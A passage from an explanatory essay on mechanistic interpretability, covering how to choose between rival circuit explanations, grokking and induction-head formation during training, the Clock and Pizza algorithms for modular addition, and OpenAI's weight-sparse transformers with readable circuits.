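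Comparing a circuit with random circuits protects against one that looks good by luck, but not against a second good circuit, because the comparison doesn't include the best rival. The exclusive-or network that averages two circuits also shows that the three ideals can conflict. Either circuit alone preserves the answers but leaves out the other, which could do the job by itself. Together they include everything but aren't as small as possible. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small create much the same difficulty, since they take over when researchers disable the original ones.

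Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if a circuit passes these tests at a suitable significance level, there is reason to believe it is explanatorily faithful, not just behaviourally faithful. But they concede in a footnote that the levels used in practice may give "much too weak evidence" for this.

Researchers have already had to choose between competing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two teams, one led by Bilal Chughtai and the other by Dashiell Stander, that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both teams' explanations seemed valid, but in 2024 Wilson Wu and others pointed out that the proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

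To help with such cases, *Evaluating Explanations* borrows criteria from the philosophy of science. The most important ones for choosing between rivals are simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*,

where accuracy means how probable *E* makes the observed data. Any small repair must then either fit the data less well or make the explanation more complicated.

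This would rule out an account that works only if exceptions are added, but it can still leave several candidates. Two very different explanations can each be better than all the explanations similar to them. For example, the counting and difference accounts are about equally simple and fit the outputs of an exclusive-or network equally well, so the criterion separates them only if the data include the results of interventions. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, since it didn't single one out in their experiments.

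They also suggest that an explanation should account for all the network's states, and that researchers should give causal evidence that whatever they leave out makes no difference. Formal guarantees like those of Hadad and colleagues would help too, because they cover the inputs between the tested ones and would expose differences like the one between the two exclusive-or circuits at 0.5. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating mechanistic claims on five dimensions, so that a claim doesn't rest on a single score, but they still list the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

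### What the analyst chooses

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition", a single correct way to divide it into parts. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and which is more useful depends on what the biologist wants to know. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

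This pluralism fits the two descriptions of *h*₁. "Counts the inputs" and "detects at least one input" differ in precision, and both are true if the researcher says how precise she means to be. Choosing between them is no more suspicious than rounding a number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person asking. They can still believe in a unique ur-explanation, but only if the explanations that suit different people are all simplifications of it.

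Pluralism doesn't help when two accounts contradict each other at the same level of detail. When both inputs are 1 and *h*₂ is missing, the network should output 2 if it uses the counting circuit alone, but 0 if it uses the difference circuit alone. Both accounts can't be right, even if the people who hold them have different interests. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, so they have this kind of conflict in mind.

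Whether circuit analysis resembles post-hoc explanation depends on how the researcher arrived at one account rather than another. If interventions on the model ruled out the alternatives, the account is a finding about the mechanism. In the analysis of Claude's addition, for example, removing the features for a pair of digits had an effect that the schoolbook method couldn't explain. When a network has two redundant circuits, the redundancy is also something the researcher discovers about the mechanism, and a complete account includes both circuits.

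If rival accounts pass all the same tests and a researcher picks the one she finds most natural, her preference has decided between them, and the result is much closer to a post-hoc explanation. Anyone choosing between the two algorithms that fitted Méloux and colleagues' exclusive-or network is in this position. It may be temporary, since a new intervention could still distinguish the algorithms. The conflicting explanations from Chughtai's and Stander's teams were in a similar state when Wu and others compared them. They couldn't both be right, so at least one team had described a mechanism that the model didn't have.

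An explanation based on a perfect score from an unrestricted alignment map is clearly post hoc, because the analyst could have obtained that score for almost any algorithm. Explanations based on linear maps are harder to classify, because they depend on an assumption about how networks store information that may be true of some features and false of others. A researcher who uses a linear map can at least run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits that copy just as well, she has no reason to think the trained network uses it.

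## What changes when the analysis reaches into training?

Researchers can save versions of a network throughout training, starting with the untrained one, and watch a circuit form. This work bears on algorithmic transparency, the one notion in Lipton's scheme that concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. Other researchers change the training procedure to produce circuits that are easier to read.

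### What Lipton wanted to know about training

Lipton asks whether training will converge and whether it leads to a unique solution. This matters in practice partly because some systems retrain automatically on new data. If engineers can prove that training always finds the same best solution, they have some reason to expect the retrained model to work properly.

A small example shows why this is harder for networks. If the right output is always three times the input, a linear model with one weight, *y* = *wx*, has an error of (*w* − 3)² when *x* is 1. The error has a single lowest point, at *w* = 3, and slopes down to it from both sides. Training that takes small enough steps downhill will end there, whatever the starting weight.

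With two weights in a row, as in a deep network, the output is *y* = *uvx*. The error is (*uv* − 3)², which is zero when *u* = 1 and *v* = 3, when *u* = 3 and *v* = 1, and for infinitely many other pairs. The starting values determine which pair training reaches. If both weights start at zero, the error is 9 but the slope is zero in every direction, so training never changes them.

All the successful pairs compute the same function in much the same way. In larger networks, two solutions may give the same answers by different methods, and a convergence proof wouldn't show how either one works. Circuit researchers have therefore worked backward, first finding out what a network has learned and then tracing how it learned it.

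### Watching the addition circuit form

Nanda and colleagues trained their addition network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on these unseen sums jumped to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues knew from the finished network which five frequencies the circuit used. They then took two measurements, which they call progress measures, on earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss is the network's error when they keep only those five frequencies in its output. Excluded loss is its error on the training sums when they remove those five and keep everything else. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should do little harm to a network that relies on memory,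 while a network that relies on the circuit should fail.

| Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Error on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorisation) | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

So the circuit formed gradually, well before anyone could have noticed it from the network's answers. The sudden improvement came when the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The circuit can do the job with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure.

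Barez and colleagues describe how Vikrant Varma and others developed this idea in 2023 by explaining grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, which differ in how efficiently they use their weights. Varma's group predicted two new effects and then found both. In ungrokking, a network that has learned to generalise loses the ability when training continues on a smaller dataset. In semi-grokking, the delayed jump reaches only partial accuracy. These predictions are better evidence of understanding the training than the progress measures, which only describe a run that has already finished.

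No one could have calculated the two losses during the original run, because no one yet knew the five frequencies. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier versions in retrospect. Nanda and colleagues describe their own reverse engineering as "post-hoc" and say they can't predict when a jump will happen. Their measures also apply only to small networks trained on this one task.

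### The sudden arrival of induction heads

Something similar happens in language models, on a larger scale. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers at different stages of training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses the earlier text. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale after the model had seen between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability, on average, at the later position. The advantage then stayed about the same for the rest of training, whatever the size of the model.

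Induction heads formed in the same period and seem to have caused the change in the models' predictions. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared several times. But they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and an induction head would predict "Dursley" again.

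To test whether induction heads cause the sudden improvement that accompanies them, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer for information about the previous token, so they let every head mix in this information directly. One-layer models, which normally never show the sudden improvement, then showed it, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual. Together with experiments that deleted the heads in small models, this is strong evidence of causation. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational and based on as few as 15 saved versions. These models may learn to combine their layers at that point, with induction heads being only one of several results.

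*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the kind of proof Lipton had in mind. Its simplified two-layer transformer sees a list of items with labels, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. If each item is a list of 64 numbers, the model has 28 × 64² = 114,688 parameters. The paper proves that training changes the parameters along only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these mattered, one for each step of an induction head: looking back at the previous token, finding the match and outputting what followed it.

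Muşat and colleagues also prove that the three always appear in a particular order, and that the time they take grows with the square of the length of the list. But the proofs rest on strong assumptions that no one meets when training a real language model. All the weights start at zero, every training step averages over all possible data, and the data have no preferred direction. The timing result also assumes that only the three important quantities can change.

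### Does training always find the same algorithm?

A unique solution seems even further off. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. They varied one setting, the attention rate α:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention.

The network is an ordinary transformer at α = 1 and always gives both numbers the same attention at α = 0. Zhong and colleagues report that networks with a high α mostly used what they call the Clock, the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found, while those with a low α used what they call the Pizza, the midpoint method that Yip and colleagues later explained in detail. The change from one method to the other was sharp, and it came at a higher α in wider networks.

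Only the Pizza's scores should depend on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one frequency in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula only about 75 per cent. Many other networks used neither method in a clean form. Among networks that answered every validation sum correctly, only 34 per cent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clear circles, and between 6 and 12 per cent of deeper ones did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

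In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the contrast between the Clock and the Pizza. They downloaded an example of each from Zhong and colleagues and examined all the neurons with the same frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the same disc of midpoints. The neurons in the Clock network also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to identify a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues also misdescribed a middle step, since they modelled the neurons with products of waves where a sum of two waves fits better.

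*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds a method common to both kinds of network by describing them more abstractly. It compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which certain sets of remainders identify a number. For example, 23 is the only number below 35 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7. In a network, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together leave only one. Whether two networks have learned the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

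Even at this level, architecture can make a difference. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave a network the two numbers side by side instead of adding their representations, the points filled a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions rather than a disc. Two networks with the same architecture can still use different frequencies.

### Why one frequency wins

Recent theory explains where the frequencies come from. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron starts with random weights, which are a mixture of all the possible frequencies, and ends up with just one frequency. The paper proves that the frequencies compete within each neuron. The frequency that remains is the one that starts out strongest and with its input and output waves best aligned.

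A simplified growth rule shows how a small lead can decide the matter. Suppose that a frequency of strength *x* grows at the rate *x*². After a time *t*, a frequency that started at *x*₀ has the strength

*x*₀ / (1 − *x*₀*t*).

If one frequency starts at 1 and another at 1.1, then at *t* = 0.9 the first has reached 10 and the second 110, so a 10 per cent lead has grown to a factor of 11.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts the order in which a network learns its frequencies. In one experiment, the numbers were encoded as a mixture of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

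These results give engineers an account of why training works, which Lipton thought deep learning lacked, at least for one task. They also show why we shouldn't expect a unique solution here, since the random starting weights determine the frequencies. But the main proofs of He and colleagues are for neurons that square their inputs, which neurons in ordinary networks don't do, and researchers chose the task because they already understood its mathematics. Lipton wanted confidence about unseen data, and a company can't use these proofs to predict what a language model will learn from next year's text.

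### Forcing most of the weights to zero

Even if researchers can't predict which circuits training will produce, they may be able to make it produce simpler ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by training language models on Python code while limiting how many connections each neuron could have. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread one concept over many places, so there should be less superposition to untangle.

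After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets all the others to zero. It keeps every weight at first and gradually fewer as training continues, until only about one in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. It also limits activations, but more mildly, so that about one in four is nonzero.

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a second program learns which nodes to delete to leave the smallest circuit whose loss on the task is at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. A node is a small unit, such as a single neuron or one channel of an attention head, and deleting it means freezing its activation at its average over the training data.

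At any given task loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same procedure found in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since performance on the task collapsed when the team deleted only the circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the network intact.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

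1. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening mark. One is active for both kinds of mark, so it detects that there is a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. Later, an attention head looks back from the end of the text. It uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive signal makes the model write a double mark, and a negative one a single mark.

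Some invented numbers make the second step clearer. Suppose that the opening mark has a matching score of 5 and nine other tokens have a score of 0. The head gives each token attention in proportion to *e* raised to its score, so the opening mark receives

*e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + 9) = 148.4 / 157.4 = 0.94

of the total. If the type signal is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens carry no signal, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94. This is enough to tell the two cases apart.

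The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Leo Gao and colleagues hope that someone could therefore find such a circuit by following its connections, without choosing a task first. But some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so their labels are fully accurate only for this task.

A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, led to a more demanding test. The model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens therefore give the same average as one among 5. The team correctly predicted that a long nested list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They may use the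 same kind of average, though a different mechanism could also fail on long lists.

### The price, and a way back to ordinary models

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its readability, but the team couldn't get far beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. Each readable circuit still took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the team had picked the tasks because they looked simple.

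They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges that translate activations between the two models at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, and translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. The same method had a weaker effect in a second task, about where Python needs a colon.

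A bridged sparse model is another replacement model, so it raises the same doubts as the one used for attribution graphs. The experiment shows that the dense model has a direction for the type of mark, but it doesn't show that the dense model finds and copies this information in the same two steps as the sparse model.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* gets its sparse connections after training, by approximating each weight matrix *W* as a product *AB* in which most entries of *A* and *B* are zero. At matched accuracy, this took less than 1 per cent of the data that rival methods needed to train their replacements, and one version uses only the weights and no data. The sparse connections seem to help, since splitting the matrices exactly into dense factors didn't bring the same advantage. However, when the method replaces all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices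 of GPT-2 small at once, the small errors add up, and the nonzero values need further training. The resulting model is close to GPT-2 small but not quite the same.

### Built to be readable, but not yet read

A weight-sparse transformer fits Madsen and colleagues' definition of the intrinsic paradigm because its engineers designed it to be explained. But training produces only a large collection of numbered channels and weights. Nobody knew that channel 985 detected quotation marks until the team had isolated the circuit, looked at its activations and tested their description with interventions. They did this after training, so the explanation is also post-hoc. Bereska and Gavves divide the work by stage, but that doesn't settle whether "intrinsic" or "post-hoc" applies to the model.

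Engineers can design a model for readability without deciding what its parts mean. In a weight-sparse transformer, for example, they choose only how many connections the model has, and training determines what each one is for. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, they choose the concepts in advance.

Readability also comes in degrees. The same pruning program works on dense and sparse models, and finds a smaller circuit in the sparse model. Sparse training changes how much work it takes to find out how a network operates, but it removes weights gradually, so there is no obvious moment at which the network stops needing post-hoc explanation.

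Sparse training by itself therefore makes a network more transparent if transparency means being able to learn the mechanism, but not if it means actually knowing it. On either view, researchers still need evidence that a circuit is correct, because even a small circuit can be wrong. Leo Gao and colleagues warn that freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches the model. They say full confidence would require a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.
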